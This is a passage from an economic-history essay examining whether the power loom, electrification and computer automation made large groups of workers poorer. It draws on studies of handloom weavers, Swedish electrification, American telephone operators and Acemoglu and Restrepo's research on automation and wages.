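Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so many people took it up. Wages then collapsed, as this table of the cotton trade shows. Wages are in old pence per week, not adjusted for prices. The figures come from Acemoglu and Johnson, except the 1815 wage, which is inferred from their average for all cotton workers.

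| | 1806 | 1815 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weaver's weekly wage | 240 | about 165 | 99 | 75 (in 1830) |
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | about 200,000 | 240,000 | 200,000–250,000 |
| Power looms | very few | 2,400 (in 1813) | 14,150 | 100,000 (in 1833) |

Weavers' real wages, which had more than halved by 1820, eventually fell to about a quarter of their peak. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of provisions on average in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, and its witnesses had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for the weavers gave similar accounts. If anything, the wage figures understate the fall, because weavers worked longer hours as their rates dropped. A weaver reportedly worked four days a week in the golden age, and was usually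 said to work six days of 14 to 16 hours in the 1830s.

### Why the weavers stayed

By 1820, cotton factories paid about 124 pence a week, more than handloom weaving, yet there were more handloom weavers than ever. Some weavers wanted to keep the independence of working at home, and the historian E. P. Thompson wrote that entering a mill meant a fall in status from a "self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant".

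There were too few factory jobs for preference to be the whole explanation. Employment in cotton factories grew by about 36,000 between 1806 and 1820. If all those jobs had gone to handloom weavers, four-fifths of the weavers of 1806 would still have been at their looms. Factory owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Few other industries near the weavers' homes in Lancashire were hiring in large numbers before the 1820s.

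### Was it the power loom?

Weavers' weekly pay had already fallen by about 30% by 1815, more than half of the total fall in money wages up to 1820. Only 2,400 power looms were at work in 1813, against more than 200,000 handlooms. For the years before 1815, these figures do not support Acemoglu and Johnson's view that the power loom was the main cause of the collapse in weavers' wages.

Even in 1820, power looms could have produced only a small part of the cloth. Allen estimates that by then a power loom wove about as fast as a good handloom weaver. It could run for perhaps 75 hours a week, compared with the 47.5 he assumes a weaver worked. On those figures, the 14,150 power looms did the work of about 22,000 handloom weavers, or a tenth of the number then at work. Many handloom weavers were slower than the good weaver in Allen's comparison, so the true share may have been somewhat higher.

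An oversupply of weavers fits the early fall in wages better. The cotton industry was still growing, from 4–5% of British output in 1805–1807 to 7–8% in 1811–1813, and the number of weavers grew too. When employment rises while wages fall, the supply of workers is usually growing faster than demand. High pay had attracted newcomers to a trade that anyone could enter, and they would eventually have competed the premium away even without the power loom. War probably made things worse, because Napoleon's blockade and the American trade embargo disrupted exports, and many soldiers came home looking for work after peace in 1815. Nobody has convincingly measured how much each factor contributed.

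Oversupply explains why handloom weavers lost their wage premium much better than it explains why their wages then kept falling. On Allen's figures, weavers had lost their advantage over building labourers by about 1817. If the end of the boom had been the only problem, their wages should have settled near a labourer's, where they had been around 1770. Instead, by the middle of the century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as handloom weavers.

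The power loom is the obvious cause of this second fall. By 1833 there were 100,000 power looms, and they were faster. By the same arithmetic, they could do the work of roughly 190,000 to 250,000 handloom weavers, about as many as there were at the time. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, also held that mechanization after 1820 "most decisively forced down wages".

The high earnings of handloom weavers during the golden age also helped to bring about the power loom, which ended it. Allen calculates that the first commercial power looms, from 1803, ran at only about half the speed of a good handloom weaver. They covered their costs because women operated them at low wages, factories ran long hours, and handloom weavers were then so expensive. If weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed to be almost twice as fast to break even, and manufacturers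 did not have one that good until 1822. A comparison with Ireland supports Allen. Manufacturers in Ulster went on using handlooms for linen in the 1840s, when wages there were low, and turned to power looms after the Famine had reduced the workforce and raised wages.

### How large was the weavers' loss?

Cotton handloom weavers were about 4% of the British workforce at their peak, slightly below the 5% threshold for a large group. Including their assistants, perhaps 50,000 people, would bring the share close to 5%, and including weavers of wool, linen and silk would raise it further. Allen's figure of one in ten British men weaving cotton looks too high, because he estimates a peak of about 250,000 weavers, many of them women and children, when Britain had around three million men.

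How much weavers lost depends on the starting year. A weaver who stayed in the trade from 1806 lost about three-quarters of his real income, but the fall from 1770 was much smaller. Although weavers earned 75 pence a week in both 1770 and 1830, the cost of living had risen, so they were poorer in 1830 than before the boom. Within about sixty years, mechanization raised weavers' incomes by making yarn cheap, then lowered them through the power loom. A man who wove from 1785 to 1810 probably gained from mechanization, while one who started in 1805 and was still weaving in 1830 lost heavily.

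The loss lasted until the trade had almost disappeared. Crafts reports that the number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. We cannot tell from these totals how many weavers found better work in the factories, which grew much faster after 1820, and how many died or grew too old to work while young people chose other jobs. Those who moved into cotton factories found steady pay that barely rose in real terms between 1820 and 1850. Other workers did better. Building labourers' real wages in Lancashire rose steadily, and the share of British families in lower-middle-class occupations, such as shopkeeping and clerical work, nearly doubled between 1798 and 1846, though former weavers probably got few of those jobs.

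## Did electrification make any large group poorer?

Researchers have not found any large group that electrification made poorer. The best-documented losers are some of the American telephone operators whom automatic exchanges replaced, and operators made up only about half of 1% of the country's nonfarm workforce. This looks far better than what happened in Britain, where machines took over hand spinning, the work of 8% of the population. But the evidence on electrification is also thinner. Swedish censuses before 1930 recorded no incomes, and American census takers first asked about wages in 1940, so nobody can follow the earnings of large numbers of workers from before electricity to after it.

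### What electric power changed

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Electricity let owners give each machine its own motor and place the machines in the order the work was done. Electricity's share of power in American manufacturing grew from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930, according to Damron's *Gains from factory electrification*. Damron found that North Carolina factories that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Average wages rose too, though the effects on workers were mixed.

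Electric motors mostly replaced steam engines rather than workers. But the new factory layouts, and the assembly lines that came with them, changed which workers owners wanted. The economic historian Rowena Gray found that American factories cut back on craftsmen such as blacksmiths and carpenters, and hired more people for simple manual work and more clerks, supervisors and managers. *Technological Revolutions and Occupational Change* (Gaggl, Gray and Morin, 2015) describes this as a hollowing out of the middle of the skill distribution.

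Electric ploughs mostly failed, but stationary motors in the farmyard were useful. Swedish farmers used them to thresh grain, crush fodder, pump water and separate cream, and later to milk cows. The effects on offices are harder to trace because office work was growing quickly for many other reasons. Among American women working outside farming, the share in white-collar jobs rose from about 20% in 1900 to nearly 50% by 1950.

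### Comparing places with and without the grid

Some places got electricity decades before others, partly for reasons that had little to do with their economic prospects. Until the 1890s, power companies could not send electricity far without losing much of it. High-voltage alternating current then let them build long lines from waterfalls to distant customers. Some places got power early because they happened to lie between a waterfall and a city. If these places were otherwise like their neighbours, later differences in income are probably due to electricity.

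The Swedish state utility, Vattenfall, completed such a line in 1921, joining its power stations at Trollhättan in the southwest and Älvkarleby north of Stockholm. *Like moths to a flame*, Jayes's doctoral thesis (2025), reports a study with Kerstin Enflo and Jakob Molinder that compares people born in parishes along this line with people born in nearby parishes off it. By 1930, those born along the line had incomes about 30 to 45% higher, after adjustment for individual and parish differences.

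The gains were largest for people with low incomes or only primary schooling, so inequality within the parishes along the line was lower. Unemployment there was no higher. Fewer people worked as farm labourers, and more had factory or electrical jobs or farmed independently. But most of the gain came from higher incomes within broad occupations rather than from people moving between them.

A gap of 30 to 45% is surprisingly large, since people in neighbouring parishes could have moved or commuted to the better-paid work. The line also ran through Sweden's industrial heartland, where incomes might have grown quickly anyway. Jayes and co-authors checked that the two sets of parishes had similar occupations before the line arrived, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Their data cover only about 30% of Swedish parishes. The census also left out incomes below a tax threshold,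 so the comparison is weakest for the poorest people, who matter most for judging whether any large group became poorer.

Researchers can also compare places by how well their rivers suit hydropower. Hydropower was much cheaper than coal power, so power companies had more reason to build lines near steep, fast-flowing rivers. The shape of the land does not depend on a district's prosperity, so researchers can use it to separate the effects of electricity from those of the prosperity that attracts it. Stefan Leknes and Jørgen Modalsli used this method for Norway, and Gaggl and colleagues used it for the United States.

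Gaggl and colleagues digitized maps of the American grid in 1918, 1928 and 1940 and calculated how much hydropower was available within 50 miles of each county. They then traced about a fifth of white men aged 18 to 60 from the 1920 census to the 1930 census. Their preliminary results are less favorable than the Swedish ones. Electricity made workers more likely to become unemployed and did not, on average, move them into better occupations. Workers who started in farming, however, moved into substantially better occupations, and many of them went into factories.

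Both studies find that farm workers, who were among the poorest large groups in both countries, gained. Their results on unemployment differ, perhaps partly because the American economy was already shrinking when the 1930 census began, while the Depression reached Sweden later. The American study also ranks occupations by their typical pay and does not observe what each man earned, so it could miss wage gains within an occupation, where most of the Swedish gain occurred.

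### Cheap power in a slump

Miguel Morin, who co-wrote the American study, had already found job losses in the concrete industry during the Great Depression. Electricity prices varied from place to place because the power came from different sources, and Morin used this variation to estimate how plants responded to price. Where electricity got cheaper, plants used more machinery per worker, output per worker rose, and the workers' share of the plants' income fell. The plants passed on some of the savings through lower prices, but customers bought little extra concrete, so the plants dismissed workers.

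In the terms of the task model, the machines displaced labour, and the productivity effect within the industry was too small to make up for it. One would expect this in a slump, when lower prices do little to increase building. Morin's study is good evidence that cheap electricity put some people out of work during the slump, but it does not show how much poorer they became, because it examined the plants and did not follow the dismissed workers. It is also a poor guide to how cheap power affected employment in a growing economy.

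### The telephone operators

Telephone operators are the only group for whom researchers have traced the effects on both the workers in the job and the generation that would have followed them. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all of them were young, white, American-born women, and the dominant company, AT&T, hired no Black operators until after 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross calculated in an early version of their study that operators held 1.9% of all women's jobs in 1920 and 2.1% in 1930. Because up to 40% of operators left each year, far more women worked as operators at some point, including about one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900.

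AT&T's engineers began recommending dial telephones for large cities in 1917. Each turn of the dial sent an electrical pulse to the exchange, where automatic switches connected the call. By 1940, 60% of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials.

Similar towns switched to dial service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, switched in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected the dates from company records and local newspapers. They focused on towns of up to 100,000 people, where everyone usually switched on the same day, and compared 261 towns that switched before the 1940 census with about 2,600 that did not. Larger towns switched earlier, so the comparison controls for population. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that employment had been changing differently in towns about to switch.

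The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80% as soon as a town switched to dial service. That removed about 1.5% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, but the share of these women in work did not change. More became typists and secretaries (up 0.5 percentage points) or worked in restaurants (up 0.8 points). The move to restaurant work was most common among those aged 16 to 20, whose occupations paid about 2% less on average after the switch.

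The employment result is less certain than it sounds. The best estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the share in work, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The lost operator jobs equaled 0.66% of the young women in the group, so the margin of error just includes the possibility that every lost job left one more woman without work. The growth of secretarial and restaurant jobs makes this unlikely. But employment did fall after the switch in the cities that the Depression had hit hardest, which fits Morin's findings on concrete.

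The effect on wages is even less clear. Feigenbaum and Gross found no systematic fall in young women's pay, but they could not rule out changes of 10% in either direction. If the task model is right, λ is 0.5, the dial did not raise output, and nobody could change jobs, a 1.5% loss of work would lower the group's wage by only 3%. The true effect was probably smaller because these women could change jobs, so the study would almost certainly not have detected it.

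### What happened to the women who already had the job

Women usually changed their surnames when they married, which makes them hard to find in the next census. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that volunteers had built on the genealogy website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Where possible, they matched each operator with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhood. They tested whether the difference between operators and these women changed more in towns that had switched to dialling.

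The table gives the effect of the switch, in percentage points, by the operator's age at the first census.

| Outcome at the next census | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator in the telephone industry | −5 | −7 | −14 | −9 |
| Still in paid work | −4 | −3 (uncertain) | −7 | −4 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those still working | +7 | +13 | +9 | +11 |

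The figure in the first row is much smaller than the fall in operator jobs because many operators would have left the job anyway. Older women lost the most work, probably because more of them had planned to stay. Few operators found other jobs with the telephone company or ran switchboards for other employers. Those who were still working ended up in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had.

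These figures imply that ten years later, the switch had left roughly 8 in 100 operators in towns that switched either out of work or in a lower-paying occupation. About 4 in 100 were out of work because of the switch. About 40% of the women in the sample were still working, and 11% of those were in a lower-paying occupation because of it, which is about another 4 in 100 operators. Some of those who stopped working may have had husbands whose income replaced theirs, and the count misses women who were in better-paid occupations but earned less for a while.

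The women often fared worse soon after the switch. The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had done neither. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less. The census comparison can leave out such losses because a woman whose town switched in 1921 had nine years to recover before the next census. It can also include temporary losses if the town switched in 1929, only a year before that census.

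So some incumbent operators were absolute losers. They were also counterfactual losers, because the comparison is with similar women in towns that kept their operators. But even if every operator had become poorer, they would have made up only about 0.5% of the workforce, below the 5% that counts as a large group.

### Does dialling belong to electrification?

Automatic telephone exchanges ran on electrical pulses and switches, so they were among the further inventions that electricity made possible. If we attribute the harm from the power loom to mechanization, we should arguably attribute the harm from the dial to electrification.

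However, the dial had little to do with the spread of electric power. Telephones had used electricity since the 1870s, so operators already worked with electrical equipment, and exchanges did not depend on the arrival of the grid. Feigenbaum and Gross treat electrification as a separate change that might have distorted their results. They found that the number of electricians per head did not rise when a town switched to dialling.

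The dial also raised productivity much less than electric power did. It saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, and telephone companies usually raised their charges when they introduced it. It was an almost pure case of "so-so" automation. The operators' experience therefore helps show what happens when a machine abruptly takes over one occupation, but it is poor evidence of what electric motors did to workers. Whether the dial counts as electrification hardly matters here, because there were too few operators to change the answer about large groups.

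### Why did electricity spread its gains more widely than steam?

Reichardt (2025) argues in *Scale-Biased Technical Change and Inequality* that steam favoured large firms and electricity favoured small ones. Excluding fuel, a 50-horsepower steam engine cost as much per year as three or four unskilled workers. The equivalent cost for an electric motor running on purchased power was nearly 200 times lower, roughly one worker's weekly wage.

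Suppose a steam engine costs £1,000 a year plus £1 per unit of output, and an electric motor costs £5 a year plus £2 per unit for purchased power. These prices are invented, except for the 200-fold gap in fixed annual costs. A workshop that makes 200 units pays £1,200 with steam and £405 with electricity. A factory that makes 5,000 units pays £6,000 with steam and £10,005 with electricity. Electricity keeps the workshop in business. If steam were the only choice, the workshop might have to close and its owner might have to work for the factory. Fewer owners would then share the profits, so the income of those who remained would rise relative to wages.

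To test this, Reichardt compared American states between 1850 and 1950, using coal deposits to predict where steam would spread and hydropower potential to predict where electricity would. A 1% increase in steam capacity raised the average size of a manufacturing establishment by 1.1%, and a 1% increase in electric capacity lowered it by 0.4%. The ratio of average profits to average wages also rose with steam and fell with electricity, by similar amounts. Hydropower potential had no effect on establishment size before 1900, when few factories used electricity, which suggests that the estimates reflect electric power and not some other advantage of hilly states.

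Dutch records of what people owned when they died, covering more than a million deaths between 1878 and 1927, support the same conclusion. Steam raised wealth inequality within municipalities, and electricity lowered it. In Enschede, a textile city, inequality rose sharply, but there was no significant increase when textile entrepreneurs and their spouses were excluded from the data.

This is strong evidence about the owners of firms, but it doesn't show much about who became poorer. Both technologies mainly affected the very top of the Dutch wealth distribution and had little effect on the rest. If a steam engine makes one mill owner rich and leaves everyone else's wealth unchanged, everyone else is a relative loser but no one is poorer. The theory also can't explain why the Swedish gains went mostly to people with low incomes.

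A simpler explanation is that the machines of the Industrial Revolution took over the main task of large occupations, such as spinning and weaving, while electric motors mostly replaced other sources of power. On Swedish farms, motors took over only some of the workers' many tasks. *Electrifying equality* (2024), a column about the Swedish research, also emphasizes new occupations that workers with only primary schooling could enter. Timing helped too. By 1900, fast-growing factories and offices could hire people who left farming, whereas the spinners' villages often had no other work.

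Electricity may also have strengthened some workers' position in strikes for better pay. But the gains in the Swedish parishes did not depend on how many workers there belonged to unions. Unions may still have mattered, since the eight-hour day and universal suffrage, both won around 1920, applied to every parish regardless of union membership.

The role of skills is the least settled part of the explanation. Jayes reports the economic historian Suvi Heikkuri's finding that production workers' incomes in Sweden grew faster than white-collar workers' during electrification. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that electric motors raised demand for skilled workers in American factories, while Gray found that workers at both ends of the skill range gained at the expense of those in the middle. Secondary and higher education were expanding quickly in Sweden, which would have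 held down educated workers' pay regardless of electricity's effect. Electricity may therefore not have consistently favoured either skilled or unskilled workers.

### Who became poorer, and who might have

Some telephone operators became poorer, and some of the concrete workers who lost their jobs in the Depression very probably did too. Factory craftsmen such as blacksmiths are a possible third group. Demand for them fell relative to demand for other workers, but Gray's data do not follow individuals, so they cannot show whether the craftsmen moved into worse or better jobs.

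Because of the missing intercept problem, comparisons between places cannot show whether electrification made a large group poorer in the economy as a whole. Suppose that people born along the Swedish line earned 35% more than their neighbours. Electricity might have raised incomes along the line by 35% and left the neighbours' incomes unchanged. It might also have raised incomes along the line by 20% and lowered the neighbours' by 11%, because workshops without power lost customers to those that had it (1.20 / 0.89 ≈ 1.35). In the second case the neighbours would be counterfactual losers. If cheaper goods from the electrified parishes benefited everyone, the gap would instead understate the gains from electrification.

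National trends in Sweden make large absolute losses unlikely. Incomes became more equal across the country, which Bengtsson and Molinder attribute largely to the growth of more productive jobs in manufacturing and offices, and to people's ability to move into them. The parishes without early power were part of that growing economy, so if electrification hurt their residents, they most likely gained less than they would have otherwise.

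The answer is less certain for the United States. The mass unemployment of the 1930s makes it hard to tell how electricity affected workers in that decade, and the linked census records that Gaggl and colleagues used leave out women and Black workers. The most important gap may be domestic servants, a much larger group than the telephone operators. Electric appliances took over part of the servants' work, and the systematic review in Jayes's thesis lists domestic service among the occupations where machines displaced workers but nobody has measured how many.

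## Did computers make any large group poorer?

Computers probably did make a large group poorer, at least in the United States. American men without a college degree earned less in real terms in 2016 than their counterparts had in 1980, and they were a much larger group than Britain's hand spinners. The latest estimates suggest that automation lowered their wages by about 8%. That figure depends on how much money the machines saved, which economists have measured reasonably well for industrial robots but not for software.

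### Why machines took over routine work

A conventional computer follows instructions, so it can take over a task only if somebody can write down the steps. Economists call such tasks routine. In *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, Restrepo (2025) contrasts earlier machines, which mostly replaced muscle, with machines that can do complex work without a person guiding them. The second kind spread quickly after the 1970s as microprocessors improved.

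Routine work can be difficult and well paid. A machinist needs years to learn to cut metal parts precisely, but an engineer can specify every cut in advance for a computer-controlled machine tool to make. Cleaning a hotel room takes much less training, but nobody could write instructions that cover every mess.

Industrial robots took over much of the welding, painting and assembly in factories, and computer-controlled tools took over cutting metal and wood. Software came to handle orders, payrolls and records. According to Restrepo, between the 1960s and 2022 routine factory jobs fell from 25% to 12% of employment among men without a college degree, and routine office jobs fell from 55% to 35% of employment among women without one. Most of these workers or their successors found other jobs, so whether they became poorer depends largely on what those jobs paid.

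### American wages since 1980

Between 1980 and 2016, the average real hourly wage in the United States rose by about 29%. It rose by 10.6% for women without a college degree and fell by 6.5% for men without one, according to census data in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025). The research site Economics Observatory reports a larger fall of 10–20% for men without a degree between 1980 and 2017, while the wages of men with degrees rose. It uses median weekly pay rather than average hourly wages, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of price index also affects the estimates.

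The figures for men who did not finish high school also vary. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 paper on automation and wage inequality reports that these men's real wages fell by 15% after 1980 in one place and by about 8% in another, because the two figures come from different data. The 8% figure is the better one to compare with the paper's model, because both are based on the same census data.

### How Acemoglu and Restrepo measured displacement

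The 2022 paper divides American workers into 500 groups by sex, five levels of education, five age bands, five ethnic categories and whether they were born in the United States. No survey records how many tasks each group lost to machines, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred it from the labour share, the part of an industry's income that goes to workers. When a machine takes over a task, some of the money that used to pay a worker goes to the machine's owner, so the labour share falls.

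They looked at 49 industries and estimated how much of each industry's fall in labour share went along with three signs of automation: more robots, more specialized software and more dedicated machinery. These signs account for about half of the differences between industries. They then divided each industry's loss among the groups according to how much routine work each group did there:

**task displacement = the sum, over all industries, of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (the group's specialization in routine jobs there) × (fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)**

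Suppose a group earns half its pay in car factories and half in hospitals. Automation has cut the labour share by 20% in car factories and not in hospitals. Within car factories, the share of the group's pay that comes from routine jobs is 1.5 times the share for the average car worker. The group's displacement is then 0.5 × 1.5 × 20% = 15%.

*Supplement to "Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality"* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) includes a small correction in its derivation. Automated tasks become cheaper, so buyers spend less on them, and the labour share falls by a little less than the share of tasks that workers lost. If workers had received 60% of the car industry's income, the correction would raise the 15% to about 16.5%.

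By this measure, Restrepo estimates that the average American worker lost about 15% of their 1980 tasks by 2016. Workers without any college education lost 25%, and graduates lost few. Groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks had their wages fall 17% relative to other groups. This relationship did not exist before the computer era, which is good evidence that these groups were not already falling behind for some other reason.

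### From relative losses to absolute ones

The 17% is only a relative loss, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the task model to estimate the gain that all groups shared. They estimated from the data how strongly groups compete for one another's jobs, but they had to assume several other things:

- Machines took over only routine tasks, and within an industry every group lost its routine tasks at the same rate.
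- λ, the ease of substitution between tasks, is 0.5.
- Machines cut the cost of the tasks they took over by 30%. This figure comes from industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo applied it to software and other machinery as well.

With these assumptions, automation raised the average wage by about 5% between 1980 and 2016 and lowered the real wages of men without a high-school degree by 8.8%. The paper's introduction and its table of results give slightly different figures for losses like this one, but the differences are too small to matter. Automation explains a bit over half of these men's loss if their wages fell by 15%, or all of it if they fell by 8%, depending on which wage data one believes.

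The 30% cost saving matters even more, because nobody has comparable estimates for payroll software or cash machines. On a rough calculation, if machines had cut costs by 60%, the average wage gain would have been about twice as large, and the loss for men without a high-school degree would have shrunk to around 4%. It is therefore possible to accept the paper's findings on relative wages and still doubt that automation made these men much poorer.

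### Two counts of the losers

The 2022 paper makes it possible to count losers in two ways.

| | Number of groups | Share of the 1980 population | Wage used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups whose real wage fell between 1980 and 2016 | 121 | 53% | The group's own wage in 1980 |
| Groups whose real wage automation lowered, in the model | 131 | 42% | The wage the group would have had in 2016 without automation |

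The groups in the first row are absolute losers, whatever caused their losses. Those in the second row are counterfactual losers, and some, like the porters in the invented copying machine example, earned more at the end than at the start.

Both shares are far above the 5% threshold for a large group. But the 53% probably overstates how common low wages had become by 2016, because many more Americans went to college in the meantime and the groups with falling wages shrank. Neither share comes from tracking individual workers.

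### Losing the well-paid jobs

The 2022 model assumes that similar workers earn the same wherever they work, but many don't. Some jobs pay more than their holders could earn elsewhere because of unions, licensing rules or employers who pay extra to keep people working hard. Economists call this extra pay a rent. *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026, adds rents to the model and revises the estimates.

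Firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a factory pays a welder $27 an hour, the welder could earn $20 elsewhere, and a robot could do the work for $24. If the factory buys the robot, it saves $3 an hour and the welder loses $7. The country is $4 an hour worse off, because it now spends $24 on a task that a worker worth $20 elsewhere could have done. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, a summary for MIT's news office, gives the similar example of call-centre technology that could make a business less productive and still raise its profits.

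Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for lost rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, by ranking the workers in each group by wage. For every 10 percentage points of task displacement, wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of the group and by 25–30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles, as one would expect if exposed workers had lost their best jobs. Exposed groups also moved out of industries and occupations where pay is unusually high, few people quit, and people who lose their jobs earn much less afterward. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the automated jobs had paid about 35% more than those workers could earn elsewhere.

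The table compares the wage changes in the data with the estimated effect of automation from 1980 to 2016.

| | Change in the data | Effect of automation, ignoring lost rents | Effect of automation, including lost rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a college degree | −6.5% | −2.4% | −8.0% |
| Women without a college degree | +10.6% | +2.4% | −2.2% |
| All workers | +29% | +4.5% | +0.5% |

Women without a degree are counterfactual losers in these estimates, though they earned more in 2016 than in 1980. Their estimated loss is weak evidence because it is so close to zero that a somewhat larger cost saving would turn it into a gain. The result for men is more robust. Automation would have lowered their wages by 6.8% if the lost jobs had paid only 20% extra, and by 9.0% if they had paid 50% extra.

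Most of the men's loss now comes from lost rents. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation cannot explain the real wage declines of many less-educated groups without them. In the older model, displacement explained about 80% of all real wage declines without any rents. They think that model counted some of the lost rents as ordinary displacement. This is plausible, but the case for large absolute losses now depends on a quantity that is hard to measure, because rents are difficult to separate from extra pay for skill or for unpleasant or dangerous work. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for working conditions using a 1977 survey of workers.

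In the revised estimates, automation also brought little net gain in productivity. Cost savings raised total factor productivity by 3%, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 90% of this gain, or 60% if those jobs paid only 20% extra. American productivity grew by about 30% over the period, so almost all of that growth must have come from other technologies.

Some of those other technologies were also computers. Computers helped people design products, find information and do their existing tasks, and the estimates leave these uses out. If these uses raised the wages of men without degrees on balance, then computers as a whole cost these men less in wages than automation did. Nobody has a good estimate of how much less, and better tools do not always raise their users' wages.

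### Robots and local wages

Comparisons between places give more direct evidence that computer-controlled machines lowered some people's pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Carmaking areas got many more robots than areas full of offices. To separate the effect of robots from that of American booms and slumps, they predicted each area's robot use from its older mix of industries and how fast the same industries had adopted robots in Europe.

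According to Restrepo's summary, one more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's wages by 0.7% relative to other areas, and each extra robot removed about three manufacturing jobs. Employment fell most among men without a college degree. The study also estimated that each robot per thousand workers raised national output by about 0.3%. If wages in areas without robots rose by the full 0.3%, wages in an area that added one robot per thousand workers would still have fallen by about 0.4%.

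According to the Economics Observatory, commuting zones lost 6.6 jobs per robot while the country as a whole lost 3.3, probably because cheaper goods created work elsewhere. Leah Boustan, Jiwon Choi and David Clingingsmith studied computer-controlled machine tools, which spread in metalworking after 1970. They found that employment fell in the exposed industries but total local employment did not, because workers moved into other industries.

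These effects are too small for robots alone to explain a 6.5% fall in the wages of a group as large as men without degrees. If computers caused the fall, much of it must have come from office software and other machinery, for which the evidence is less direct.

### Could something else explain the falling wages?

Wages fell for American men without degrees during decades when imports grew, unions shrank and the real value of the minimum wage dropped. These changes hit many of the same workers as automation did.

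Imports are the easiest to rule out as the main cause. Competition from China grew fastest after 2001, but the wages of less-educated men were already falling in the 1980s. George Borjas and Valerie Ramey estimated that trade raised graduates' relative pay by only 1.3 to 2.6 log points between 1976 and 1990. Offshoring is harder to separate from automation, because replacing American workers with foreign suppliers can also lower an industry's labour share. The 2022 paper concludes that its displacement measure partly captures offshoring.

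A lower minimum wage would mostly hurt the worst-paid people in each group. But the losses associated with automation are largest well above the middle of each group, among people who earned far more than the minimum. Acemoglu and Restrepo also report that their results hold when they control for minimum wages. The minimum wage may still explain some of the fall at the bottom, especially for women, who were more likely to earn it.

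The supply of graduates cannot explain an absolute fall in non-graduates' wages either, at least in the canonical model. The number of graduates grew more slowly after about 1980, which would raise their relative pay. But it still grew, which should have made non-graduates scarcer and raised their wages.

Employers may have come to pay more for schooling for reasons unrelated to which tasks machines took over, in which case some of the wage loss attributed to automation has another cause. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* addresses this by comparing groups with the same education, while also controlling for sex and for the growth of different industries. The estimated wage loss per 10 points of displacement then falls from 24% to about 20%. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) similarly finds that about a quarter of automation's apparent effect on wages comes from shifts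 in how much extra employers pay for schooling. Most of the effect remains in both studies. Neither study establishes whether people with little schooling in 2016 differed from those in 1980 in ways that also lowered their pay. As more people went to college, those who did not may have had worse prospects to begin with.

Weaker unions are the most serious rival explanation. Losing a union job and losing a high-rent job to a machine would look much the same in wage data, since both would hurt the better-paid workers in a group most. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested rival explanations by measuring how much of each group's pay came from the industries each one affected. They concluded that neither the decline of unions nor firms' growing market power played a major role. They also found evidence that workers moved out of high-paying industries and occupations, which counts against the union explanation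 because weaker unions would mainly lower the pay of people who stayed.

But unions and automation affect each other, so it may not be possible to divide the blame between them. A strong union can raise wages, which makes machines more attractive to employers, but it can also stop employers from installing them. Acemoglu told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the 2022 findings do not fully rule out non-technological explanations and that workers' bargaining power affects the pace of automation. Automation was probably the largest single cause of the relative losses, but it is less certain that it caused most of the absolute fall.

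### Why did wages at the bottom not fall everywhere?

Workers in other rich countries used the same kinds of software and robots, and firms in several European countries adopted robots sooner than American firms. If automation necessarily made less-educated workers poorer, their wages should have fallen there too.

The Economics Observatory, citing Hoffmann and colleagues, reports that the pay gap between more- and less-educated workers grew in almost every industrialized country, with the United States an extreme case. Relative losses were widespread, as one would expect if a shared technology caused them, but absolute losses were not. In Sweden, average wages rose between 1985 and 2013 in every group that Edin and colleagues defined by age, sex and education, even though mostly the same occupations were shrinking as in the United States.

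Part of the explanation is that Swedish wages grew faster. Sweden's median real wage rose by nearly two-thirds over those 28 years, while the average American wage rose by less than 1% a year. At the Swedish rate, a group could fall 20% behind and still end up about 30% better off (1.65 × 0.80 = 1.32). At 0.7% a year, the same group would end up about 3% poorer.

Sweden's strong unions and its spending on retraining probably helped too. The high wage floors that unions negotiate can reduce employment, and a comparison of wages alone would miss people who stopped working. That omission is unlikely to explain the modest losses Edin and colleagues found, because they followed workers' total earnings over the whole period.

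In the United States, by contrast, wages understate the harm. A smaller share of men without college degrees are working or looking for work than in the 1970s, and Restrepo reports that employment fell more in the groups that lost more tasks.

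## How much does the answer depend on how welfare is measured?

For American wages since 1980, the answer depends a great deal on how inflation is measured. In the census data that Acemoglu and Restrepo used, men without a college degree earned 6.5% less in real terms in 2016 than in 1980. That is a fall of less than 0.2% a year, and economists' estimates of annual inflation differ by more than that.

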